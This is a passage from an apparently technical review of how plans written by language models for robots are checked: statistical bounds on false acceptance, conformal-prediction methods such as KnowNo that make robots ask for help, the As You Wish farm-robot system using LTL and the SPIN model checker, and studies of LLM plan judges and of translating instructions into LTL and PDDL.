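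Hossain and colleagues found, however, that large models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from one provider, so choosing a checker from a different company is not enough. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while most of the other models it compared had correlations around 0.9 with each other. That result is based on 62 questions and concerns how far answers deviated from a standard. It is a reason to test a particular pair of models on the robot's own plans before relying on them.

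Engineers can also choose a checker that works differently from the planner. There is no obvious reason why a geometric simulator would miss the same collisions as a language model. A model checker is similarly independent if people wrote its rules, but not if the planner's own language model wrote them.

Accuracy also depends on how the checkers' verdicts are combined. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote would overrule a single checker that correctly objected to a robot's plan. A robot that stopped whenever any checker objected would catch that error, but it would also stop for many mistaken objections, so disagreement is often a better reason to ask a person than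 to reject the plan.

To measure how much B adds, a team has to test B on plans that A wrongly approved. In the example, A wrongly approves 5 of every 1,000 plans, so collecting 100 such approvals takes about 20,000 plans, unless engineers write bad plans on purpose.

### How many plans a claim needs

Testing the whole system takes even more plans if the claim is ambitious. Let a failure be a false acceptance by the whole system. If plans fail independently at rate *p*, the chance of *n* plans in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

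*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For typical robot experiments, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives a bound of 13.9 percent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 percent after 50. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 plans, a team needs about 30,000 plans without a failure. The 95 percent means that a system that failed more often than the bound would pass such a test less than one time in twenty.

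Twenty robots that each make ten plans an hour produce 30,000 plans in 150 hours. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million would take 3 million plans, or about twenty months of continuous running. If one plan fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n* for *n* plans, so the one-in-10,000 claim needs about 47,000 plans. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same statistics to learned controllers, finds that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit to be certified.

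Someone also has to notice the failures. At 30 seconds a plan, reading 30,000 plans takes 250 hours. If the readers miss half of the bad plans that get through, the bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. Finding no failures in 30,000 plans would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 5,000.

Engineers can save time by testing the checker on bad plans only. If 5 percent of plans are bad and fewer than one plan in 10,000 may fail, the checker has to miss fewer than 0.2 percent of the bad ones. By the same rule, showing this takes 1,500 bad plans without a miss. But the shortcut works only if the 5 percent is right and the test plans resemble the bad plans that the planner writes. A checker that catches 1,500 plans that drive a robot into a stairwell may still miss a blocked emergency exit.

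The independence condition is also hard to meet. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials often share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. If a hospital robot repeats 300 errands 100 times each, it makes 30,000 plans, but the evidence may be closer to that from 300 independent trials, for which the bound is 1 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when tests may be correlated, a run without failures can justify less confidence than a run with a few, because the unbroken run may be a sign that the tests are repeating one another.

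Records from normal operation can supply many test cases with little extra effort, provided they contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, with two missed dangers and two needless interventions. If the log recorded only "four failures", nobody could tell how many were dangerous. They show that even cautious attempts to use such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Rejected plans are also hard to assess because they never run, so someone has to simulate or read them to find out whether the rejection was right.

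### When the model or the site changes

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the failure rate in service is the same as in the test. A new language model can make different mistakes, including ones that the old checker catches poorly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires tests to use the version of the software that the claim covers. A count of the old planner's successful plans cannot simply be applied to a new planner, although a proof about the robot's brakes can still hold, as Hobbs and colleagues noted.

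A new site can change a robot's error rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose a robot fails on one in 100 errands that pass a staircase and never on others. In a building where one errand in 1,000 passes a staircase, it fails on one errand in 100,000. In a building where one in ten does, it fails on one in 1,000.

Old evidence still has some value if there are good reasons to think the new site is no harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate this value for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. In their example, if an assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The calculation assumes the car's software stays the same, so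 it doesn't justify counting tests made with an earlier language model.

### A calibrated threshold for asking

A failure rate describes many plans together and cannot tell a robot which plan to doubt. Conformal prediction addresses that by using past cases to turn a model's confidence into a set of plausible answers, with a chosen limit on how often the set leaves out the right one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots controlled by language models. Their method, KnowNo, lets a robot act alone when only one action is plausible and makes it ask a person otherwise. (Obi and colleagues' safety gate also defers to people, but by fixed rules.)

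KnowNo has the language model propose four next actions and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then asks the model which option is right and reads off the probability the model assigns to each. These probabilities can be badly wrong, so KnowNo calibrates them on past cases in which people have marked the right action. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action, so a high score means the model rated that action as unlikely.

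With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10 percent, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the scores, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the threshold. In general, for *N* cases and an error target *ε*, the threshold is the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

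Suppose that the 90th smallest score is 0.82. The plausible set then contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. Ren and colleagues use the example of a counter with a plastic bowl and a metal bowl, which is unsafe in a microwave. With invented probabilities, two requests might come out like this:

| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
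|---|---:|---:|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | 0.02 |

For the vague request, both microwave options reach 0.18, so the robot asks which bowl. Only one option reaches 0.18 for the clear request, so the robot acts.

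The guarantee still holds with a worse model, but the robot asks for help more often. If the model had often given the right action a tiny probability during calibration, the 90th smallest score might be 0.97. Every option with a probability of at least 0.03 would then enter the set, and the robot would ask about the clear request too. The robot can also make confident mistakes, which the 10 percent target allows for. If the model gave the metal bowl a probability of 0.91, the robot would put it in the microwave without asking.

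The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 cases, the true rate for any one calibration set typically differs from 90 percent by about 3 percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold to be 99 percent sure of meeting the target with their particular set. Labelling 400 single-step cases took about an hour and a half.

Tasks with several steps need another adjustment. If each of five steps had an independent 10 percent chance of error, the whole task would succeed only 59 percent of the time. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. A threshold based on these scores covers the whole task.

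### KnowNo's experiments

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in 2023, mostly with Google's PaLM 2 language model. In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to requests that were vague about the object, the number or the position. With a target of 85 percent success and 200 trials for each kind of vagueness, KnowNo's success rate stayed closer to the target than that of any alternative. One alternative, Simple Set, is uncalibrated and adds options from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds the target. At some success rates, KnowNo needed up to 24 percent less help than Simple Set.

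They then ran two experiments with physical robots. In the first, an arm sorted toy food to match a simulated person's tastes, but had information about only some of those tastes. This experiment had 50 trials per method. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled vague and potentially unsafe requests, such as the one about the bowls.

| Experiment and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
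|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Food sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% of trials |
| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | never |

Asking for help nearly doubled the share of correct plans in the food task, but the robot asked in 92 percent of trials, so it hardly replaced human confirmation. In the kitchen, the robot chose the correct plan more often than its target required but completed only 76 percent of tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and not the grasping and moving that follow.

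When Ren and colleagues switched the kitchen planner to GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards the last two answer letters, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87 percent, but the robot asked for help in 86 percent of cases. The language models in these experiments are long out of date, so the help rates are weak evidence about current robots, but a weaker model still has to ask for help more often to keep the same rate of correct plans.

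### Robot teams and later work

The number of options can grow quickly with the number of robots. If each of three robots has 20 possible actions, there are 8,000 joint actions to compare. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) designed S-ATLAS for such teams in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*. It has the robots choose one after another. Each robot is given the choices already made and forms a set of plausible actions from its own 20. If a set contains more than one action, the software can restart the step with the robots in a different order, and after a fixed number of attempts it asks a person for help. Because each robot has its own set, the person can see which robot is uncertain.

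The target still applies to the whole team's mission. Wang and colleagues report that their method needs fewer requests for help and less computation than using one model to plan for all the robots, and that this advantage grows with team size. They assume that the robots carry out every action without error.

Later work has mostly tried to make robots ask fewer, better-targeted questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) gives examples where KnowNo asked unnecessarily or acted when it should have asked, and has the model write an explanation of the task before it scores the options. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets of plausible options, and reports substantially fewer requests for help, including in tests on physical robots with unfamiliar tasks.

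*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies the method to translating instructions into temporal logic, a problem from formal verification. When one language model is unsure about part of the formula, a second model forms its own set of options, and the software keeps only the options in both sets. It asks a person only if more than one remains. The calibration has to allow for both models' errors, because if each set leaves out the right option in 5 percent of cases, their overlap can leave it out in up to 10 percent. If both models leave it out in the same cases, the overlap does so in only 5 percent, so shared mistakes do less harm here than in a chain of checkers.

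*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) combined conformal prediction with a check of the formula's meaning, and *ENCP* (2026) applied conformal prediction to robots that navigate using a camera and written instructions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The error target applies to the average over all cases like those in the calibration set. If 5 percent of requests involve something dangerous, a robot with a 10 percent error target could get every one of those wrong and still meet the target. A machine can have a good average and still handle one kind of situation badly, as Waymo's driverless cars did with stopped school buses. A hospital that cares about medicines could calibrate separately on errands that involve them, but it would need enough labelled examples of each kind.

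Errors can also concentrate among the cases where the robot acts alone. In KnowNo's kitchen experiment, 13 percent of plans were wrong and the robot asked for help in 67 percent of cases. If all the wrong plans came from the other 33 percent, the robot was wrong in 39 percent of the cases where it didn't ask. The real figure may be much lower, but the error target alone does not rule out this worst case. Anyone who wants to remove human confirmation should directly measure how often the robot is wrong when it doesn't ask.

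New cases must also resemble the old ones. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) lists three ways robot data break this condition: each step depends on earlier ones, conditions change over time, and experts label only some of the cases. KnowNo handles the dependence between steps by scoring whole tasks. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* addresses the other two by updating the threshold during operation, even when labels arrive only occasionally. Neither method helps on the first day in a building that differs sharply from the old one.

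The right action must be among the options. KnowNo's fifth option covers actions that the model failed to list, and a person who chooses it can say what to do instead. But the robot describes the scene to the language model in words, and if its camera misses the plastic bowl, the model may choose the metal one without asking for help. KnowNo learns which actions are right from what people marked as correct, so if they considered only the user's wishes, the guarantee covers those wishes but no safety rules. If a user really wants the metal bowl in the microwave, the robot will put it there unless another check prevents it.

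### When the person answers wrongly

Ren and colleagues assume that the person always chooses the right action when it is in the set, and stops the robot when it isn't. They name this as a limitation. To see what happens without the assumption, let *q* be the share of all cases in which the robot asks, and *h* the share of those requests that the person answers wrongly. A task can then fail for two reasons. The set may leave out the right action, which happens in at most *ε* of cases, or the person may give a wrong answer, which happens in *q* × *h* of cases. The chance that at least one of these happens is no more than their sum:

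failure ≤ *ε* + *q* · *h*

If a robot has a 5 percent error target and asks for help in 20 percent of cases, and a person answers 10 percent of those requests wrongly, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5% + 20% × 10% = 7%. This bound holds even if the person and the model tend to go wrong on the same cases. It covers only planning failures. Because it counts a safe stop as a failure, the share of harmful actions may be smaller.

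A stricter target can make the bound worse. If the designers lower *ε* to 1 percent and the robot has to ask in 70 percent of cases, the bound with the same person is 1% + 70% × 10% = 8%. The person's error rate may also rise as the robot asks more often, because people who approve many requests can stop reading them closely.

The formula can also be used to compare selective asking with having a person confirm every plan. If that person makes mistakes at the same rate *h* on all plans, selective asking has the smaller error bound when *ε* + *q* · *h* is less than *h*, or when *h* is greater than *ε*/(1 − *q*). In the example, this threshold is 5%/80%, or 6.25 percent. A person who is wrong about 10 percent of plans therefore does worse than the robot that asks selectively. Confirming every plan is safer if the person is wrong about 2 percent, but it requires five times as many decisions.

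In practice, *h* will differ between the two arrangements, and between the user who made the request and a remote operator, so a team has to measure it on the questions the robot asks, with the people who will answer them. The way the robot presents its options could matter too. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) gives evidence that people can make good use of conformal prediction sets, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers still lack a deep understanding of how these sets help people decide. A person may also know something the model doesn't, such as that the plastic bowl is cracked, and a good question should let them say so.

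## Experiments that check a plan against the instruction behind it

KnowNo asks a person whenever more than one action seems plausible, but Zuzuárregui and Carpin's farm-robot system in *As You Wish* can run without asking anyone. It uses language models to interpret the instruction and a model checker to compare the plan with that interpretation, so the results are directly relevant to whether software can replace human confirmation.

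### Two agents, an arbiter and a model checker

Along with the user's instruction, the system receives a list of the robot's possible actions, the GPS boundary of the farm and the layout of the trees. It then goes through six steps:

1. A planning agent, which runs Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4, writes the plan. A program checks that the plan is well formed.
2. A specification agent, which runs the same model, turns the instruction into an LTL formula without access to the plan.
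3. The software compares how many tasks each agent found in the instruction. If the numbers differ, the specification agent tries again.
4. Spot, a program for working with temporal logic, generates sample runs from the formula. Each run is a sequence of events that satisfies it.
5. OpenAI's GPT-5 acts as the arbiter and compares the sample runs with the instruction. If they don't match, the specification agent writes a new formula.
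6. The model checker SPIN searches for any way of carrying out the plan that breaks the formula. If it finds one, the planning agent receives the error and writes a new plan.

All the models share a limit of ten retries per instruction. If a plan passes SPIN within that limit, the robot starts work.

In one example, the instruction tells the robot to drive to the northernmost tree and read the temperature. If the reading is below 30 °C, the robot should measure carbon dioxide (CO2), and otherwise it should take a thermal picture. With shortened names, the specification agent's formula was:

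drive to tree ∧ X(read temperature ∧ X((below 30 ∧ X measure CO2) ∨ (30 or above ∧ X take picture)))

In one of Spot's sample runs, the robot drives to the northernmost tree, reads the temperature, finds it low, and measures CO2. This run matches the instruction, so the arbiter should approve it. If the planning agent had swapped the two branches, the robot would take a picture after a low reading, and SPIN would return that run as a counterexample.

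A farmer who can't read LTL can still read the list of steps in a sample run, so a person could do the arbiter's job. The system has a setting for this, but Zuzuárregui and Carpin used GPT-5 instead in their experiments.

However, a few runs cannot reveal everything about a formula. The CO2 formula puts no limit on what happens after the last measurement, so a plan that followed the instruction and then drove the robot into a ditch would pass. The formula also requires each event to come immediately after the previous one, so a harmless pause for the sensor to settle could make a good plan fail.

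Because both agents run the same Claude model, they may misread an instruction in the same way. The plan will then satisfy the formula, and SPIN will report no errors. Only the arbiter can catch such a mistake, so Zuzuárregui and Carpin chose one from a different company. However, large models from different companies also share many errors.

### Results from 70 attempts

Zuzuárregui and Carpin report results for 14 missions, their term for requested jobs, with five attempts at each. Four of the missions came from farmers. Explicit missions state conditions in numbers, such as "less than 30°C", while implicit ones use words such as "low". A conflict is an objection from the arbiter or SPIN after the two agents have agreed on the number of tasks.

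| Type of mission | Attempts | Successes | Conflicts | Conflicts recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit (5 missions) | 25 | 24 | 6 | 5 |
| Implicit (5 missions) | 25 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers (4 missions) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 63 | 16 | 10 |

The system seems to do worse when the wording is vague. Two missions were tested with both explicit and implicit wording, and the system succeeded in all ten explicit attempts but only seven of the ten implicit ones. Location also caused problems. The system succeeded in only two of five attempts at a short mission that required samples from the north, centre and east of the orchard, and Zuzuárregui and Carpin report that language models still have difficulty with spatial reasoning.

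The farmers' missions went perfectly, but there were only four. Zuzuárregui and Carpin chose them from about 50 examples supplied by two farms, selecting missions that the robot could carry out. None of the farmers used conditions, so the plans were lists of steps without branches. Switching from an orchard to rows of vegetables required only four more robot actions, a map of the new field and a few lines of context.

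Zuzuárregui and Carpin do not report the false acceptance rate, the figure that matters most for replacing a human check. An attempt counts as a success in their table only if the models agree, SPIN passes the plan, and the plan does what the user wanted. A failed attempt could therefore be a wrong plan that the system approved or a plan that it never approved, and they do not report the two separately.

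Seven attempts failed. If the system approved the plan in all seven, a tenth of its approvals were wrong. If it approved none of them, its 63 correct approvals would still be compatible with a false acceptance rate of almost 5 percent by the 3/*n* rule. The rate could be higher, because the attempts repeat only 14 missions. The implicit version of a mission with nested conditions failed three times but produced only two conflicts, so at least one attempt failed without a recorded conflict from the arbiter or SPIN. Either the agents never reached the arbiter, or the checks passed a wrong plan.

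A recovered conflict may also be less reassuring than it sounds. One instruction said to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading at each tree, two readings at each tree, or two readings taken between the trees. The arbiter rejected the first formula, then accepted another from the specification agent. The models chose an interpretation without checking it with the person who wrote the instruction.

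### A row longer than the field

One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds, based on a rough estimate of the field's length. The field measures about 285 by 275 feet, so a row parallel to either side would take the robot 15 to 25 feet past the edge. The models had the correct dimensions. One of the four farmers' missions in the results is a 300-foot mission, apparently this one, and it counts as five successes out of five.

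That is correct by the test's definition, because the plan delivers the 300 feet the user asked for. But a plan can match its instruction exactly and still send a heavy machine onto a road.

The type of formula partly explains why the specification agent did not require the robot to stay inside the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin restrict the agent to co-safe LTL, a fragment in which a finite run is always enough to show that a formula holds. This suits jobs that come to an end, and it lets Spot produce short sample runs. It also excludes the operator G ("always"), so the agent cannot write that the robot is always inside the field. The agent could have written (inside field) U finished, which is permitted and requires the robot to stay inside until the job is done. But nothing in the instruction prompted it to, since people who ask for a row of beans do not usually add that the robot should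 stay off the road.

Even this formula would have helped only if the world model tracked the robot's position, instead of recording "plant a row" as a single event with no length.

Human confirmation might also have failed, because the farmer believed the field was long enough and would probably have approved a plan that read "plant 300 feet". A map showing the row crossing the boundary, or a program that compared 300 with 285, would have been more useful.

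Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need constraints that apply to every mission. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) describes one way to add them. Its system, AutoSafeLTL, starts with safety rules already written in LTL and tests whether every run that satisfies a new formula also obeys the rules. If a run does not, a language model uses it as a counterexample to revise the formula. None of the resulting formulas violated the rules. A simpler option for the farm robot would be to have SPIN check each plan against both the boundary rule and the mission's formula.

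The rules themselves need checking too. AutoSafeLTL's running example is a traffic rule of the form "if A always holds, then B always holds", where B includes having arrived at the destination. Read literally, the rule can require a car to be at its destination from the moment it sets off.

### Deciding which agent made the mistake

SPIN can show that a plan and a formula conflict, but not which of them is wrong. *As You Wish* uses fixed rules to decide which agent is at fault. If the agents disagree about the number of tasks, or the arbiter rejects the sample runs, the specification agent must try again. Once the arbiter has approved the formula, the system treats any further disagreement as the planning agent's mistake. Zuzuárregui and Carpin adopted these rules because the two agents otherwise kept changing their answers without settling on one. They call the choice of which agent to blame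 the system's "most philosophical limitation", and they found that it caused the most trouble with complex missions.

If the arbiter approves a wrong formula, the system can turn a correct plan into a wrong one. Suppose the specification agent reverses the CO2 condition, so that the formula requires a measurement at 30 °C or above, and the arbiter approves it. A correct plan then fails in SPIN. The planning agent receives the error and swaps the two branches in its plan. The revised plan is wrong, but it passes with a formal proof that it satisfies the specification.

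Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried several ways of letting the agents discuss their disagreements and found that even trivial information biased the results. The formula may come to describe the plan instead of the instruction, in which case the plan will pass whatever it does. The researchers therefore let the agents share only the number of tasks, which lowered the success rate but gave them more confidence in the plans that passed.

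Whenever SPIN rejects a plan, the error message still gives the planning agent a clue about the formula. A plan that passes on the fifth try is therefore weaker evidence of two independent readings than one that passes on the first.

### Asking a language model for the verdict

This machinery is worthwhile only if it works better than asking a language model whether the plan is right. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on a simplified version of PlanBench, a collection of planning problems. Each problem describes in words a starting situation, a goal, a plan, and what each action requires and changes. The checker has to decide whether the plan is valid.

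In the direct approach, the language model reads the problem and judges the plan itself. In the formal approach, it writes an LTL formula of the form F(goal) and a world model that includes the plan, and the model checker NuSMV gives the verdict. GPT-5 was right on 99.59 percent of plans with the direct approach and 95.89 percent with the formal one. The second figure excludes the 6.87 percent of cases in which NuSMV could not process GPT-5's output. Counting those cases as failures lowers it to about 89 percent.

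The published percentages can be converted into approximate numbers of errors:

| Outcome per 1,000 plans | Direct verdict | Formal model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invalid plan approved | 2 | 3 |
| Valid plan rejected | 2 | 36 |
| Undecided | 0 | 69 |

The formal approach did worse mainly because it stopped more good plans. Both approaches accepted bad plans, the more dangerous error, almost equally often. The formal approach also took three times as long. With the older GPT-4o, the direct verdict was right on 80 percent of plans, while the formal one was right on 52 percent of the cases it decided.

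This is strong evidence that a good language model can follow a short plan step by step when someone has spelled out the rules of the world, but much weaker evidence about robots. PlanBench states its goals and the effects of every action, whereas a farm robot has to work out what "low" means and may have an outdated map. The problems have also been public for years, and Dantas and colleagues warn that such test problems may be in language models' training data.

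The formal approach still has advantages that an accuracy score does not measure. It produces a world model and a formula that an engineer can inspect, and a rejection comes with a counterexample that identifies the failing step. The model checker always gives the same verdict on the same files. If it can't process a file, the case is undecided, which is a clear reason to call a person.

Some of its errors are also avoidable. GPT-5 had to write a new world model for every plan, and Ramani and colleagues found that some of these models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. A robot's owner could instead write and test the world model once, leaving the language model to translate only the goal. *As You Wish* partly does this, using an ordinary program to convert each plan into SPIN's input language and a language model to write only the formula.

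A model checker should have a larger advantage on plans with many branches, where a reader can easily overlook one. There is little evidence on this so far, because the verified systems in Dantas and colleagues' survey handle only 5 to 30 actions.

### Missing, unnecessary and misplaced steps

Household tasks are harder to judge than PlanBench problems because their basic requirements, such as putting water in a kettle, aren't written down. A checker has to supply that knowledge. *VerifyLLM* uses a language model to do this and looks for missing steps, unnecessary steps and steps in the wrong place.

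*VerifyLLM* gives the example of a plan for making tea: check the timer, heat the water, prepare the cup, pour the tea, add sugar, stir, pour the tea, serve. The plan never adds tea to the water, and it pours twice. The method first has a language model translate the task into a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). A language model then considers each action in turn, along with the neighbouring actions and the facts named in the formula, and decides whether to keep, move or remove the action, or insert a missing one before it. The process repeats until the plan stops changing.

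The formula has a much smaller role here than in *As You Wish*, since no model checker compares it with the plan and Spot checks only its syntax. For a short version of the tea task, "Heat water, add tea, serve", the formula is F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve). This requires all three events but doesn't specify their order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water satisfies it.

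The experiments used 71 household instructions and compared each plan with a reference plan. The plans came from small language models with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. With Claude as the checker, the results were:

| Average per plan | Before checking | After checking | After checking, without LTL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missing actions | 10.28 | 10.17 | 10.25 |
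| Extra actions | 9.14 | 8.32 | 8.25 |
| Order errors | 16.48 | 9.47 | 9.80 |

Checking the plans removed seven ordering errors per plan, and checking without the formula achieved about 95 percent of that improvement. Checking hardly reduced the number of missing actions, which, according to *VerifyLLM*, include safety checks and preparatory steps.

The measure of order errors also overcounts them. It compares the two plans position by position, so one extra step at the start puts every later step out of place. If the reference is "heat water, add tea, serve" and the robot's plan is "check timer, heat water, add tea, serve", the measure counts four order errors, although the three shared steps are in the right order. The best F1 score in the study, which combines precision and recall on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.65. This is too low for a checker that works alone, though a stronger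 model might do better.

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) obtained better results without temporal logic in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*. They used 100 episodes from TEACh, a dataset in which people steer a simulated household robot through jobs such as making a sandwich. People chose all 1,408 actions and made some mistakes, such as picking up a remote control during a cooking task. One language model, the judge, marked unnecessary or missing actions and gave reasons. Another, the planner, revised the sequence. This process ran for up to five rounds.

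Recall is the share of real errors that the judge marked, and precision is the share of its marks that were real errors. Human annotators decided which actions were errors.

| Judge | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall, several rounds | Precision, several rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
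| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% | – | – |

The ranges cover four planners. The study's summary reports "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", but no pair of models achieved both. The pair with 90% recall had 80% precision, and the judge with 100% precision missed about a third of the errors. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance of precision and recall.

Even a judge with 90 percent recall would catch all three errors in a plan only 73 percent of the time, if its misses are independent.

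The judges mostly missed errors that depended on events far apart in the sequence, such as picking up an object long before using it. They also removed some necessary steps. When the goal was to set a dinner table, a judge marked the second "pick up plate" as a repetition, although the table needed a second plate. A rule checker might not have done better, since the two actions are identical and only the goal makes the second one necessary.

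In 96.5 percent of cases, the judge stopped flagging errors within three rounds, but this doesn't show that the final plans were free of errors. The results also don't show how well the judges would detect dangerous actions, because most of the errors in TEACh waste time instead of hurting anyone. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels involve subjective judgment, and Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias.

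### Specifications that are well formed but wrong

*As You Wish* and the formal approach to PlanBench both depend on a language model's translation of the instruction. Software can easily detect a missing bracket in that translation, but not a missing condition.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models translate descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which is used to specify the objects, starting state, goal and available actions so that a search program can find a plan. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 percent had valid syntax and 94.4 percent described a problem that had a solution, but only 24.8 percent described the right problem. In roughly 70 percent of cases, a planner could therefore have found a valid plan for the wrong task.

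To test whether two descriptions matched, Zuo and colleagues turned each into a graph of objects and relations, added any facts the goal implied, and checked whether the graphs had the same structure. This test accepts different wordings of the same problem but is strict about format. Many translations failed because the models added object types missing from the planning domain, and accuracy rose considerably when the test ignored them. The 24.8 percent therefore exaggerates how often GPT-4o misunderstood the task.

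In their survey, Dantas and colleagues treat translation as the main bottleneck for verifying plans. They rate the evidence using GRADE, a scale from medicine with four levels: High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. They give a Moderate rating to the claim that language models produce valid LTL syntax more than 90 percent of the time, with support from at least four studies. They rate the claim about correct meaning in PDDL Very Low because it rests on one benchmark with simple puzzle worlds. Of the survey's nine main claims, seven are rated Very Low and none is rated High.

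Very Low means the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. The grades may be too high, because the survey started every claim at High, while GRADE's rules start observational studies at Low. The survey also has gaps. A repeat of its search found ten relevant papers that the first search had missed.

### What newer models get right

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at getting the meaning right. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and had each model translate each one five times. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a harder test from 1,475 computer-generated formulas, some far more complicated than anything a robot's user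 is likely to need. For PDDL, Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used goals that video-game testers had written in everyday language.

| Test | Model | Correct translations |
|---|---|---:|
| Software requirements to LTL (Newcomb and Ochoa) | GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% |
| | GPT 5-mini | 63% |
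| Generated sentences to LTL (Bayat and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 67% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47% |
| Game testers' goals to PDDL (Balyo and Chrpa) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |

Accuracy varies more between the tests than between most of the models. In the video-game study, which used a carefully designed prompt and goals from a single field, all six models exceeded 92 percent. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) used requirements whose meaning depended on context. Given five examples, GPT-4o produced valid syntax 78 percent of the time but the right meaning only 15 percent of the time. A system built for the task got the meaning right only 28 percent of the time. A team therefore can't apply an accuracy figure from one kind of instruction to another.

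Some of the models' apparent mistakes come from flaws in the tests. Bayat and colleagues used language models to rephrase their test sentences, then had people review the rephrased sentences that no model had translated correctly. The reviewers rewrote 29 percent of the rephrased sentences, which raised average accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points.

Repeated attempts can improve a translation when something outside the language model tests the result. *PDDLCoder* (2026) has a language model revise its PDDL over several steps, and produced workable plans for 89.6 percent of 711 problems. Earlier translation methods reached at most 45.3 percent, and language models that wrote the plans directly reached at most 74.5 percent. The improvements in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) also came mainly from translations that a planning program could solve,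 and much less from better syntax. But a solvable problem may still not be the one the user described, as GPT-4o's results on *Planetarium* illustrate.

Writing formulas with valid syntax is now close to a solved problem. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 137 errors in their 450 formulas, and only two were in syntax. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true even when the system violated it. These errors are especially dangerous in a checker because a formula that is too weak lets bad plans through, while one that is too strict at least stops the robot.

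For example, the hospital rule "the robot may enter the ward except during visiting hours" can easily be mistranslated as G(¬visiting hours → entry allowed). This formula is automatically true during visiting hours, even if the robot may enter then. The translation also needs G(visiting hours → ¬entry allowed). All six models had trouble with a requirement of this form, about when an operator may override an automatic mode, and only 17 percent of the translations were right.

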